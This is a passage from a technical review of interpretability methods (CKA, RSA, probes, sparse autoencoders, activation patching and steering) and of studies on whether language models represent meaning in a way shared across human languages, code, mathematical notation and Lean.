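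Large models make this worse. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) compares matrices of random numbers and finds that ordinary CKA indicates similarity when each item has many more numbers than there are items. For two unrelated sets of 200 items, with 4,096 random numbers per item, the expected score is about 4,096 / (4,096 + 200), again 0.95. The effect is usually smaller for real activations because they are less evenly spread than random numbers, but experiments on theorems could easily have many more numbers per theorem than theorems. Debiased CKA removes most of the inflation. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, show that no estimator of CKA can be entirely unbiased and propose a related distance that can be estimated without bias.

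Searching for the best layers also inflates scores. Comparing every layer of one 32-layer model with every layer of another gives 1,024 scores, and the highest will be impressive partly by luck. Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the pairs. They match each item with a randomly chosen partner, repeat the entire analysis, including the choice of the best layer, and do this 200 times. If τ is the score that only about 5% of the shuffled runs exceed, the calibrated score is

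$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\!\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right).$$

With τ = 0.95, a raw score of 0.97 becomes 0.4 and a raw score of 0.94 becomes 0. The correction can change conclusions. In comparisons of vision and language models, it lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure that only checks whether each item keeps the same nearest neighbours. That measure's chance level is low, at *k*/(*n* − 1) for *k* neighbours among *n* items, and does not depend on the size of the vectors. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) applies the same kind of shuffling to every alignment measure it tests.

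If a collection mixes number theory with topology, a random shuffle will often pair theorems from different subjects. A model that represented only the subject would then score above the shuffled baseline. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted permutations for grouped data, which here means shuffling theorems only within a subject.

### Shared symbols, length and the last token

Two statements can produce similar activations because they share symbols, even if they differ in meaning. Wu and colleagues faced a related problem with arithmetic. A model could give "5+3" and "five plus three" similar activations just because it has learned that each symbol resembles its word. So they also compared expressions with the same value but different numbers, such as "5+3" and "two plus six", and found that their activations were more similar than those of expressions with different values. For theorems,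 one can rename the variables in one version and include statements that look almost the same but mean something different.

Length can also raise the RSA score, because a long theorem tends to be long in every notation. If activations vary with length, long theorems will cluster in both English and Lean. Yuan and Su check for this with another table of distances, based on token counts and the variety of tokens in each text. Matching theorems by length is a simpler precaution. Neither method completely isolates the effect of notation, because translation also changes the tokens and wording, and perhaps the representation of the mathematics. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which compares mathematics problems across human languages, uses the term "language-associated variation" for this reason.

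Many experiments read only the activation at the last token, since it can draw on the whole text. But the running example ends in `n` in Lean and in a quotation mark in Isabelle, and the activation there also reflects the model's prediction of the next token. Dumas and colleagues show that the choice of position can change the result. They gave Llama 2 7B a prompt asking it to translate a French word into Chinese, and replaced activations in it with those from a prompt that translated a different word from German into Italian. The model produced the Chinese translation of the German word when they replaced activations at the last token of the word to be translated, but never when they did so at the end of the prompt.

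Putting every statement into a template with the same ending removes some of these differences. Li and Kim (2026) go further in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*. They subtract the average activation for each token, so that a full stop is compared only with other full stops. They also read activations at several positions, including the word where a sentence becomes ungrammatical and the token just before it, where a probe should not detect an error. Similar checks are possible for a theorem, where a probe for a changed conclusion should fail before the conclusion begins.

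### Probes across notations

To test probe transfer, researchers collect English statements with and without some property, for example being about divisibility, and save their activations. The simplest probe, which Li and Kim use, takes the average activation of each group and subtracts one from the other:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{with}} - \mu_{\text{without}}.$$

A linear probe trained on English statements learns a direction θ that separates theorems about divisibility from other theorems. After centring the activations, the probe classifies a new statement by the sign of the dot product between its activation and θ. Researchers apply the same θ to Lean statements without retraining. If half of those statements are about divisibility, guessing gives 50% accuracy. Training on Lean and testing on English is a useful second check. Using different theorems in the test also helps, because the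 probe then cannot succeed by recognising a theorem from its training data.

A more flexible probe may learn the task by itself instead of finding the answer in the activations. Yuan and Su had 54 examples per notation and up to 4,096 numbers in each, enough for an unrestricted linear classifier to fit almost any labels. They used ridge regression, which penalises large weights. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a more general check: train the same kind of probe on random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure as

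$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A probe with 92% accuracy on real labels and 88% on random ones has a selectivity of only 4 points, so most of its accuracy may come from the probe's flexibility.

Even a selective linear probe does not show that the property organises the activations. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, passed pairs of coordinates through small untrained networks. Once a network produced about 100 numbers, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from them almost perfectly, even without training the network. They therefore also predicted the activations from the coordinates. The coordinates explained about 20% of the variation in the activations of the wide untrained networks, compared with 99% in a network trained with a penalty on large weights.

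This reverse prediction can show how much of the representation the notations share. If they share one space, a theorem's meaning should explain most of the variation in middle-layer activations. If they share only a small part, a probe would still transfer well between notations, but meaning would explain little of the variation and notation would explain much more. An untrained copy of the language model gives a baseline for both the probe and the reverse prediction.

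Probes can also pick up superficial cues. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) trained probes to judge language learners' proficiency. They did reasonably well on texts from the collections used in training but not on other collections, apparently because they had learned to recognise languages and topics. A divisibility probe might similarly learn to detect the digit 2. One way to check for this is to give the same task to classifiers that use only the text. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did this for probes that predict which capabilities a query calls for. On 220 misleadingly worded queries, the probes reached 79% accuracy, compared with about 62% for classifiers based on word counts, short word sequences or sentence embeddings.

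A failed probe is also weak evidence that information is absent. In one of Saurez and colleagues' experiments, a small network with a nonlinear output stage learned division modulo 97 to about 95% accuracy. A linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%, because the information was in a form that a linear probe couldn't extract.

### Feature overlap

The Jaccard index compares the lists of features that a sparse autoencoder finds active in two texts:

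$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Suppose the English version activates features for evenness, squaring, implication and prose, while the Lean version activates features for evenness, squaring, implication, code and type declarations. They share three of six distinct features, so the Jaccard index J is 3/6, or 0.5. Two lists of 20 features with ten in common give 10/30, or 0.33. Comparing English and Lean versions of unrelated theorems shows how much overlap comes from features that respond to almost any mathematics.

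A low overlap is hard to interpret without knowing how much the features change within one notation. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, searched for rewordings of English sentences that changed the top 20 features as much as possible. In an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, replacing one word with a synonym reduced the average overlap to 0.78, and paraphrasing the sentence reduced it to 0.54. For GPT-2 the figures were 0.37 and 0.13. Typical rewordings should change the features less, and some of the change came from the model itself, since GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the single-synonym edits. Still, an English–Lean overlap of 0.3 might be low for one autoencoder and high for another, so the right baseline is the overlap between ordinary English paraphrases of the same theorem.

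The features an autoencoder finds may not be the ones the model uses. Besides the instability that Nelson and colleagues found, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them common, although the reconstructions captured 71% of the variation in the activations. This is a particular problem for Lean because it is rare in ordinary training text. An autoencoder trained on web pages might have no feature for a Lean-specific idea, which would make the model's representations look more English than they are.

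Training the autoencoder on a balanced mixture of notations should reduce that problem, and repeating the analysis with several autoencoders shows which overlaps are stable. As a stricter control, Korznikov and colleagues fix part of the autoencoder at random values and train the rest. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 on a standard measure of how interpretable the features are, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. If a partly random autoencoder finds as much overlap between English and Lean as a fully trained one, the overlap is weak evidence about the trained features.

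### Patching and steering

Activation patching directly tests whether activations from two texts are interchangeable. The researcher runs the model on a source text and saves an activation, then runs the model on a target text and replaces the activation at a chosen layer and position with the saved one before the remaining layers run.

For example, the source could be the English sentence "if 2 divides n squared, then 2 divides n", and the target could be a Lean statement with the hypothesis `3 ∣ n ^ 2`, cut off just before its conclusion. Without patching, the model should continue with `3 ∣ n`. If it writes `2 ∣ n` after patching, the English activation supplied the number and the later layers could use it in Lean. English words or nonsense would suggest that the activation does not fit the Lean context. If the model still writes 3, the result is unclear, because later layers may have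 taken the 3 from the hypothesis again.

The source and target should differ in meaning, as they do here. When they mean the same thing, a patch that does nothing looks like a success. Yuan and Su used sources with the same meaning and replaced only the part of an activation that lies along ten chosen directions:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{target}} + B^\top B\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{target}}),$$

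where the rows of *B* are the directions. The model kept 90 to 96% of its ten most likely next tokens. With ten random directions it kept about 99%, since those directions carried hardly any information. So the high figure needs support from a second test, in which Yuan and Su removed the chosen directions and found that the model's predictions changed.

To separate shared concepts from language-specific ones, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for one word across several input languages and inserted the average into another run of the model. Averaging keeps the concept and blurs the languages if the model stores them separately, but should produce a muddle if they are inseparable. In their tests, the model translated the averaged concept better than one taken from a single language. Averaging a theorem's activations across English, LaTeX and Isabelle, then inserting the result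 into a Lean run, would test the same distinction for theorems.

Patched activations may also be unlike any that the model normally produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. They found such departures with three common methods, including sparse autoencoders. Some are harmless because the difference doesn't affect later layers. Others can activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use and still produce the expected answer, which would make a patch from English into Lean look successful for the wrong reason. The basic check compares how far patched activations lie from natural ones with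 how far natural ones lie from each other. Grant and colleagues also reduce the problem by training interventions with a penalty for leaving the natural range.

Steering adds a direction to an activation instead of replacing it:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha v.$$

The direction *v* can be the same difference of averages that serves as a probe. For instance, one could subtract the average activation for English statements about odd numbers from the average for statements about even numbers, add the result while the model writes Lean, and see whether `Even` becomes more likely than `Odd`. The strength α often causes trouble, because a large enough push will change almost any output. Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiplied feature values by up to 15. Adding a random direction of the same length shows how much of the effect comes from the size of the push alone. Adding a direction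 computed from Lean statements shows how strong the effect could be. If the English direction works nearly as well at a modest α, the two notations probably share that direction.

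## Do models share representations across human languages and programming code?

Most of the evidence about shared representations comes from human languages. An English sentence and its Chinese translation can have the same meaning while sharing hardly any tokens, and researchers have far more translated sentences than formalized theorems. Some studies also cover arithmetic and programming code, which are closer to Lean.

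### The semantic hub

The idea of a shared space has a precedent in neuroscience. In 2007 Patterson and colleagues described a hub in the human brain that combines information about meaning from separate regions for sight, hearing and other senses. In 2024 Wendler and colleagues found something similar in Llama 2, a language model trained mostly on English. When the model repeated or translated single words in other languages, the representations in its middle layers were closer to English words than to words in the output language. Wu and colleagues tested how general this pattern was, and named their semantic hub hypothesis after the brain model.

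One study compared 5,260 English sentences with their professional Chinese translations in four models. For each layer, it computed the cosine similarity between the last-token activations of a sentence and its translation, then subtracted the average similarity of sentences that were not translations of each other. Translations were more similar than this baseline, most clearly in the middle layers. This was true even of BLOOM, whose training data has no dominant language.

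Next they used the logit lens to convert intermediate activations into next-token probabilities. They gave Llama 3 the beginnings of 1,000 Chinese passages and compared the probabilities of the actual next Chinese token and its English translation. Neither stood out in the early layers. From layer 17 to layer 31, almost the end of the model, the English token was more probable. In Baichuan-2, which was trained mainly on Chinese, English text instead passed through a stage closer to Chinese. BLOOM's middle layers favoured neither language. So translations can have similar activations even when the model doesn't use any one language as an intermediate step.

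For arithmetic, the logit lens result was weaker. When Llama 3 completed a sum, the numeral and the English number word were about equally probable until around layer 25, after which the numeral became more probable. A steering experiment gave better evidence that the model uses a common form, because activations from English changed a calculation written in digits. Wu and colleagues took activations from English phrases such as "Eight equals to five plus" and used them to lower the next number in expressions like "4=1+3". In up to about 90% of 846 cases, the model wrote the smaller number and then added "+1" to correct the sum, giving "4=1+2+1".

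They doubt that routing arithmetic through English words is ideal for a model, because number words are structured differently from numbers. The Danish word for 92, for instance, is built as 2 + (5 − ½) × 20. The same concern applies to theorems, since a model that converted Lean into something like English could lose the order of the quantifiers.

The experiment closest to Lean paired simple English sentences with logical descriptions. The description of "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" records the seller, the recipient and the item sold. Since the sentence and its description share most of their words, Wu and colleagues also swapped the two names in the description, which makes it false but keeps the same words. In 2,233 such cases, the correct description was still more similar to the sentence than the swapped one, although BLOOM did little better than chance.

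### Python and other programming languages

Wu and colleagues tested code much more narrowly, looking at places where Python has an obvious English counterpart, such as the comma in a list, which an English speaker might read as "and". At 6,923 such commas, Llama 2's middle layers gave "and" a higher probability than "or", "not" or the token that actually came next. Steering with the English words "start" and "end" also made the model write `range(0, end)` instead of `range(end)` in up to 67% of 159 cases. But whole functions and their English descriptions often did not have similar activations, because the correspondence was too abstract and inexact. An English theorem and its Lean version are often related in the same loose way.

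In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) had two Llama models translate short programs between seven programming languages and applied the logit lens. English words were the most common result in the middle layers, followed by programming keywords, including some from languages that were not part of the task. When one model translated a loop from Java to Rust, for example, the logit lens showed `range` and `until`, which are keywords in neither language. However, many keywords, such as `for` and `while`, are also English words, so the logit lens cannot cleanly separate English from code.

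Experiments that switched off neurons gave different results. In models trained mostly on English, it is hard to find English neurons whose removal leaves other human languages unharmed. Kargaran and colleagues did find English neurons whose removal did little damage to programming languages. If the models converted all code into English before processing it, removing those neurons should have harmed code too. They measured how well a model predicts ordinary code, so the models may still rely on English when they translate a description into a program.

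Measurements of similarity between English and code need careful controls. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026) compared solutions to the same programming problems in 11 languages. Even randomly paired programs had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.74 in every layer of every model. Program length also affected the results. The average solution had about 280 characters in Python and 1,700 in Rust, and in one layer of Qwen2.5-Coder, the rank correlation between a language's average solution length and its measured similarity to English was 0.96. After Diera and colleagues subtracted the average activation and matched programs by length, no programming language was at the centre of the others. High-level scripting languages such as Python and Ruby were closest to English.

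Programming languages may also share features that English lacks. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) cites a study by North and colleagues in which the same attention components carried information about variable types in three programming languages. The paper also cites work that found language-specific neurons alongside more general representations in the middle layers. A model could therefore connect Lean's types with those of other programming languages more easily than with anything in an English sentence.

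### How sharing depends on training

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the data. They analysed the models with cross-layer transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but use features from one layer to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, rather than reconstructing an activation. This lets researchers trace how a feature affects features in later layers.

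To measure how multilingual a feature *f* is, they counted how often it was active in each language, turned the counts into proportions $p_l$, and computed the entropy

$$H(f) = -\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l(f)\log p_l(f),$$

rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A feature that is active only in French scores 0, one that is active equally often in French and German scores 0.43, and one that is active equally often in all five languages scores 1. In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the end, whatever the share of English. A model trained on equal amounts of the other four languages, with no English at all, showed the same pattern. The 4-layer models did not, which suggests that the pattern needs a certain depth.

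Harrasse and colleagues also switched off the late-layer features for one language and added those for another. This made the correct word in the new language much more likely, though the model usually ranked it first only after further adjustments. So the model had stored at least part of the content separately from the output language. The tokenizer often split Arabic words into small fragments, and up to the third layer the model mostly reassembled them. It may have to do the same with Lean's rarer symbols and long library names.

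Shared representations seem to form early in training. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, applied Dumas and colleagues' patching method to 26 versions of EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, saved at different stages of training. In one example, while the model was translating the Estonian word for "skirt" into French, they replaced its activations with an average taken from prompts that translated "mill" between other languages. If the model then wrote "moulin", the French word for mill, the averaged activations had carried the concept without determining the output language.

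They did this for 256 pairs of nouns. For most language pairs, from early in training, the patched model produced the intended word about as often as in ordinary translation, or more often. Some of the improvement had little to do with better translation. The French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado", and EuroLLM sometimes used the "avocado" meaning when the dataset's answer was "lawyer". Averaging over several languages removed the ambiguity, because most of them have separate words for the two meanings.

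Two of their findings matter for Lean. Patching into English failed more often for rare words, so the shared representation was probably weaker for concepts that were rare in the model's training data. EuroLLM translated poorly to and from Welsh and Swahili but fairly well with Cantonese. None of the three was in its training data, but Cantonese closely resembles Mandarin. A model can apparently handle a language it wasn't trained on if that language resembles one it was trained on.

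### Language remains visible in every layer

The middle layers can still retain information about the input language. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) tested Llama 3.2 1B, one of the models in which Harrasse and colleagues had found multilingual representations in the middle layers. They used 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Spanish, Portuguese and French, and averaged the activations over each sentence. In the first, middle and last layers, at least 98% of sentences were closer to the average for their own language than to the averages for the other two. Spanish and Portuguese were closer to each other than either was to French.

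The two results are compatible. Suppose each activation is the sum of one vector for meaning and another for language:

$$h = m(\text{meaning}) + \ell(\text{language}).$$

If the language vectors are far enough apart, sentences will group by language, as Martins and Dunn found. But subtracting each language's average removes the language vector, and translations then have the same activation. Their experiment shows that the middle layers keep some trace of the language, but not whether the meaning vectors are shared. Similarly, a probe that can tell English from Lean in every layer would not show whether the model represents a theorem's meaning the same way in both languages.

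### More similarity without more interchangeability

Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether more similar features are also more interchangeable. They gave five models 250 school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and kept the problems that each model solved in all six languages, which left 60 to 202 per model. At each selected layer they trained two sparse autoencoders. One was trained only to reconstruct the activations, while the geometry-invariant version was also trained to produce similar features for activations from the same problem, whatever the language.

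They then took the features active in both of two languages and replaced their values in a run on one language with their values from a run on the other. They measured the disruption with KL divergence, which is zero if the next-token probabilities don't change and grows the more they change. They subtracted the disruption caused by swaps within one language, then divided the result by the number of swapped features. The last column of the table below counts the layers where swaps were less disruptive with the geometry-invariant autoencoder than with the ordinary one.

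| Model | Shared features, ordinary | Shared features, invariant | Average rise in CKA | Layers with less disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 16–67% | 0.19 | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 24–69% | 0.23 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 1–17% | 0.57 | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 9–39% | 0.24 | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 85–94% | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |

CKA rose in all five models, with the largest increase in Llama, but swaps became reliably less disruptive only in the two Qwen models. The extra training changed the autoencoder but not the language model, so a higher CKA could simply mean that the autoencoder had learned to encode different activations similarly.

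Even Gemma's very high overlap is weak evidence of shared mathematical representations. With the ordinary autoencoder, swapping in feature values from a different problem was no more disruptive than swapping in values from the same problem in another language. About 90% of the features were shared regardless of the problem. Across the models, the most consistently shared features responded more to things like end-of-sentence punctuation or the phrase that introduces an answer than to the steps of a calculation.

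The low figures for Llama and Phi are also hard to interpret. Each model wrote its own solution in each language, and Bogdanov and Huang aligned the solutions by counting tokens back from the end. The same position could fall at different steps of the argument in different solutions, which would reduce the overlap even if the model represented each step the same way in every language.

### One language in two alphabets

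Serbian lets researchers test the effect of alphabet separately because it is written in both Latin and Cyrillic, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without changing a word. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian to compare how alphabet, wording and language affect the features of Gemma-3-27B. The average Jaccard overlap was 0.73 when only the alphabet changed, 0.63 between an English sentence and its paraphrase, and 0.50 between Serbian and Russian in the same alphabet. It was 0.39 between an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase, compared with 0.13 between unrelated sentences.

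Karne then checked the features' labels, which language models had written. Karne selected features that were active for both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose labels described content, such as "political leaders". If the label is right, the feature should also respond to the same sentence in Serbian. The table shows how often the features failed to respond to the Serbian version.

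| Layer | English paraphrase | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

The gap between English and Serbian is somewhat inflated, because features were selected only if they responded to the English original. This selection does not inflate the gap between Serbian's Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. That gap may reflect training data, since Serbian is rare on the web and appears there less often in Cyrillic than in Latin. A missed feature does not prove that the model lost the meaning, since a related feature may have responded instead. Still, a feature labelled "evenness" from English examples might often fail to respond to `Even n`, and a researcher could not tell this from the label.

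### Convergence between different models

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that as separate models improve, their representations converge on a common statistical picture of the world, even when one model learns from images and another from text. One of the paper's experiments, described in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), compared five vision models with 11 language models on captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The vectors of separate models have no common axes, so researchers compare the pattern of similarities among items in each model. Within one model, English and Lean activations do have common axes, and the same later layers must process both. Two models could therefore have the same pattern of similarities among theorems even if each represented English and Lean separately. *Back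 into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) also disputes the evidence for convergence, finding that image and text models share coarse structure but do not match in finer detail.

### What carries over to mathematics

The experiments on human languages show that a model can learn shared features without being explicitly trained to, even when no language is dominant. They also give reason to expect less sharing with Lean, because shared representations were weaker for rare words and less common scripts, and Lean is rare in training data.

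Human languages also resemble each other more than any of them resembles Lean. Most nouns in one language have a close match in another, and people use different languages to talk about the same things in similar ways. The closest mathematical equivalent of Serbian's two alphabets is LaTeX source, such as `\forall n \in \mathbb{N}`, and the symbols it prints. In both cases a fixed rule converts one form into the other, but no such rule turns an English theorem into Lean.

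This makes some experiments hard to copy. Körner and colleagues could replace "skirt" with "mill" because each concept had its own word in every language. In the running example, one could try the same swap with "even" and `Even`, but the English "if" has no corresponding token in the Lean line. Experiments that vary the notation of the same mathematics, as Yuan and Su's do with prose, symbols and Python, are more relevant.

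## Do prose, mathematical notation and Python share a common subspace?

Yuan and Su expressed 18 reasoning concepts in six forms: English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and a structured list of steps. The concepts cover arithmetic, logic, relations, causes and space, from finding a greatest common divisor to mentally rotating a shape. Each concept has three instances with different numbers or objects, giving 324 short texts in total (18 × 6 × 3).

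Yuan and Su gave the texts to five models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters: GPT-2 XL, Qwen2.5 in two sizes, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. These were base models, trained to predict text but not further trained to follow instructions. They recorded the activation at the last token after every layer.

### Notation matters more than meaning

Their RSA used two ideal tables, one that groups texts by concept and one that groups them by form. Each model's highest concept score in any layer fell between 0.10 (GPT-2 XL) and 0.20 (Mistral). The form scores were 0.43 to 0.53, so the texts grouped mainly by form.

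The two scores are not on the same scale, though. A rank correlation with a table of zeros and ones cannot reach 1. If a fraction *q* of all pairs belong together, the highest possible score is about

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{3q(1-q)}.$$

Of the 52,326 pairs of texts, 2,754 share a concept and 8,586 share a form, so the maximum scores are 0.39 for concept and 0.64 for form. The concept scores are 26 to 52% of their maximum, and the form scores are 67 to 82% of theirs. Notation has the stronger influence in every model, but by less than in the raw scores.

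The best evidence for a shared subspace comes from probes trained to identify a concept in one form and tested on another. Their average accuracy ranged from 33% for GPT-2 XL to 60% for Mistral, compared with 5.6% for guessing among the 18 concepts. These averages cover all 15 pairs of forms, including three pairs of human languages, so accuracy between prose and Python could be well below the average.

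Two other measures provide weaker evidence. CKA between prose, notation and code peaked at 0.76 to 0.83, almost as high as between human languages. But with only 54 texts per form, even unrelated random numbers would score above 0.96. Yuan and Su also counted neurons that were about equally active in all six forms. These were most common in the middle layers, where they made up 20 to 23% of neurons. The cut-off was the 90th percentile, so about 10% of neurons would pass on average in any model, and only their concentration in the middle layers is informative.

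### Ten directions from averages

Yuan and Su averaged each concept's activations over all forms and instances to separate meaning from notation. A toy model with two concepts and two numbers per activation shows how this can work. One concept is modus ponens, the rule that Q follows from "if P then Q" and "P".

| Concept | English | Python | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest common divisor | (4, 1) | (−4, 1) | (0, 1) |
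| Modus ponens | (4, −1) | (−4, −1) | (0, −1) |

The first number depends on the notation and the second on the concept. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. PCA on all four activations would pick the first number, which varies more. The two averages differ only in the second number, so PCA on the averages picks that one.

For the real models, the analysis used 18 averages and kept the ten leading directions, which cover 85 to 87% of the variation between concepts. Eighteen points can differ in at most 17 directions, so the number of directions is small partly because the benchmark is small, and a thousand theorems might need many more.

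Within the ten directions, the concept score rose to between 0.32 and 0.37, and the form score fell to 0.12 or less. Some of this improvement was inevitable, because the method chooses directions that separate these same concepts. So Yuan and Su also extracted directions from nine concepts and tested them on the other nine, where the highest possible score is about 0.53. The table shows the concept scores as a share of the maximum.

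| Model | Full activation | Ten directions, same concepts | Ten directions, new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 26% | 82% | 53% |
| Mistral-7B | 52% | 95% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% | 95% | 58% |

The directions help with new concepts, but much less than with the concepts used to find them. For Mistral, they are only slightly better than the full activation.

The ten directions also matched well between models. Yuan and Su measured this with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds a direction in each of two sets of activations along which the same texts get strongly correlated values. The average correlation ranged from 0.79 to 0.92 across pairs of models. Since every model's directions separate the same 18 concepts, much of that agreement may come from the method.

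Averaging can even make separate representations look shared. Suppose that a toy model stores concepts in the first number when it reads English and in the second when it reads Python:

| Concept | English | Python | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest common divisor | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Modus ponens | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) |

The averages lie on a diagonal, along which both versions of the greatest common divisor have the value 0.71 and both versions of modus ponens have −0.71. The texts group perfectly by concept, even though the toy model shares nothing between the notations. The probes rule out such a complete separation in the real models, because a probe trained on English in the toy model would use only the first number and do no better than chance on Python. But the ten directions could still include both shared directions and separate ones that the averaging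 has combined.

### What the patching result measures

The second toy model also reveals a problem with the patching result. When Yuan and Su patched only the ten directions, the model kept 90 to 96% of its ten most likely next tokens. They take this as a sign that the information in these directions is compatible across notations. But in the toy model, the English and Python versions of a concept have the same value along the diagonal, so the patch changes nothing and the overlap is 100%, even though the English activation as a whole would be useless in Python. The method looks for directions along which the versions of a concept already agree, so patching them may change little.

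A high overlap may only mean that a patch changed little. Patching ten random directions gave an overlap of about 99%, patching the ten directions with the most variation gave 60 to 74%, and patching whole activations gave 44 to 56%. This is the order one would expect if the score mainly reflected how much each patch changed.

Removing the ten directions changed the models' predictions, but only slightly in the four larger models, where the KL divergence between the predictions before and after was 0.05 to 0.14. Removing five directions that carry notation had 14 to 21 times as much effect. The paper gives no figure for removing ten random directions, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect is specific to concepts.

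The reported confidence intervals are also puzzling, because in all five models the overlap for the ten directions lies above its 95% interval. Mistral's overlap, for example, is 95.5%, with an interval of 91 to 94%. The intervals come from recalculating the average on random resamples of the concepts, so they should normally contain the estimate. One possible reason is that the estimates come from the best layer and the intervals from several layers.

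It is also unclear which notations the headline figures cover. A breakdown by subject for Mistral gives the same 95.5% but labels it as English to mathematics only. If that label is right, the figure is not evidence about Python. But the label may be wrong, because the same breakdown gives 55.7% for whole activations, while the study's average for English to mathematics is 72.6%.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes a more convincing test on a Llama model, in which the source and target differ in meaning. The researchers took activations from a sum, such as 5 + 9, and inserted them into a question about months. The model then treated 14 as a month and wrapped it round to February, so the later layers could use a number from one kind of task in another. The equivalent test in Yuan and Su's benchmark would be to insert activations from an English example of modus ponens into a Python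 text about divisors and see whether the model continues with modus ponens in Python.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains that a patch that replaces only some directions can mislead even when it changes the answer as expected. Suppose the first number in an activation tracks the concept but no later layer reads it, while later layers do read the second number, which is normally 0. If the source is (1, 0) and the target is (−1, 0), patching along the diagonal turns the target into (0, 1). The second number is now 1, which may change the output as expected even though the model doesn't normally use that number to represent the concept. The same can happen with subspaces of several directions.

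### Differences in meaning between the versions

Yuan and Su generated the six versions of each text from a single specification to keep the meaning constant. For modus ponens, the English version states that rain makes the ground wet, that it is raining, and that the ground is therefore wet. The mathematical version is $P \to Q,\ P \vdash Q$. The Python version is a function:

```
def modus_ponens(p, q): return q if p else None
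```

This code only defines a function. It does not assert that p is true or that p implies q, and it returns q whenever p is true, even if p and q are unrelated. Some of the distance between the English and Python representations may therefore come from a difference in meaning.

The function's name creates the opposite problem, because a model could use the words "modus ponens" to link this text to the English version without relating the code to the argument. The structured version also names the rule, as "MP".

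The concepts are also broad. Telling modus ponens from mental rotation requires little more than recognizing the topic. Each average combines three instances of a concept, which removes much of what distinguishes one instance from another. Directions found this way might separate theorems about divisibility from theorems about topology, but not "if 2 divides n², then 2 divides n" from the same statement with 3 in place of 2. The benchmark contains no pairs of nearly identical statements that would test this.

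*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of a misleading probe. Probes on Qwen3-14B distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive tasks with 100% accuracy, but each type of task came from a different dataset. The researchers then removed everything in the activations that a linear model could predict from the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, or chance. This was inevitable, because removing information about the dataset also removed information about the type of reasoning. The experiment doesn't settle whether the model represents types of reasoning, but it shows that a perfect probe score can be uninformative. Yuan and Su avoid this problem because every concept appears in every form.

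### Prose, Python and LaTeX in a larger model

*Do LLMs Break the Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis?*, a blog post by David Noel Ng (2026), compares 12 topics from physics, mathematics and economics in English, Python and LaTeX. For kinetic energy, the Python function returns `0.5 * m * v ** 2` and the LaTeX version is `E_k = \frac{1}{2} m v^2`. Ng called every function `f` and kept the variable names very short, so the code doesn't reveal its topic through English words.

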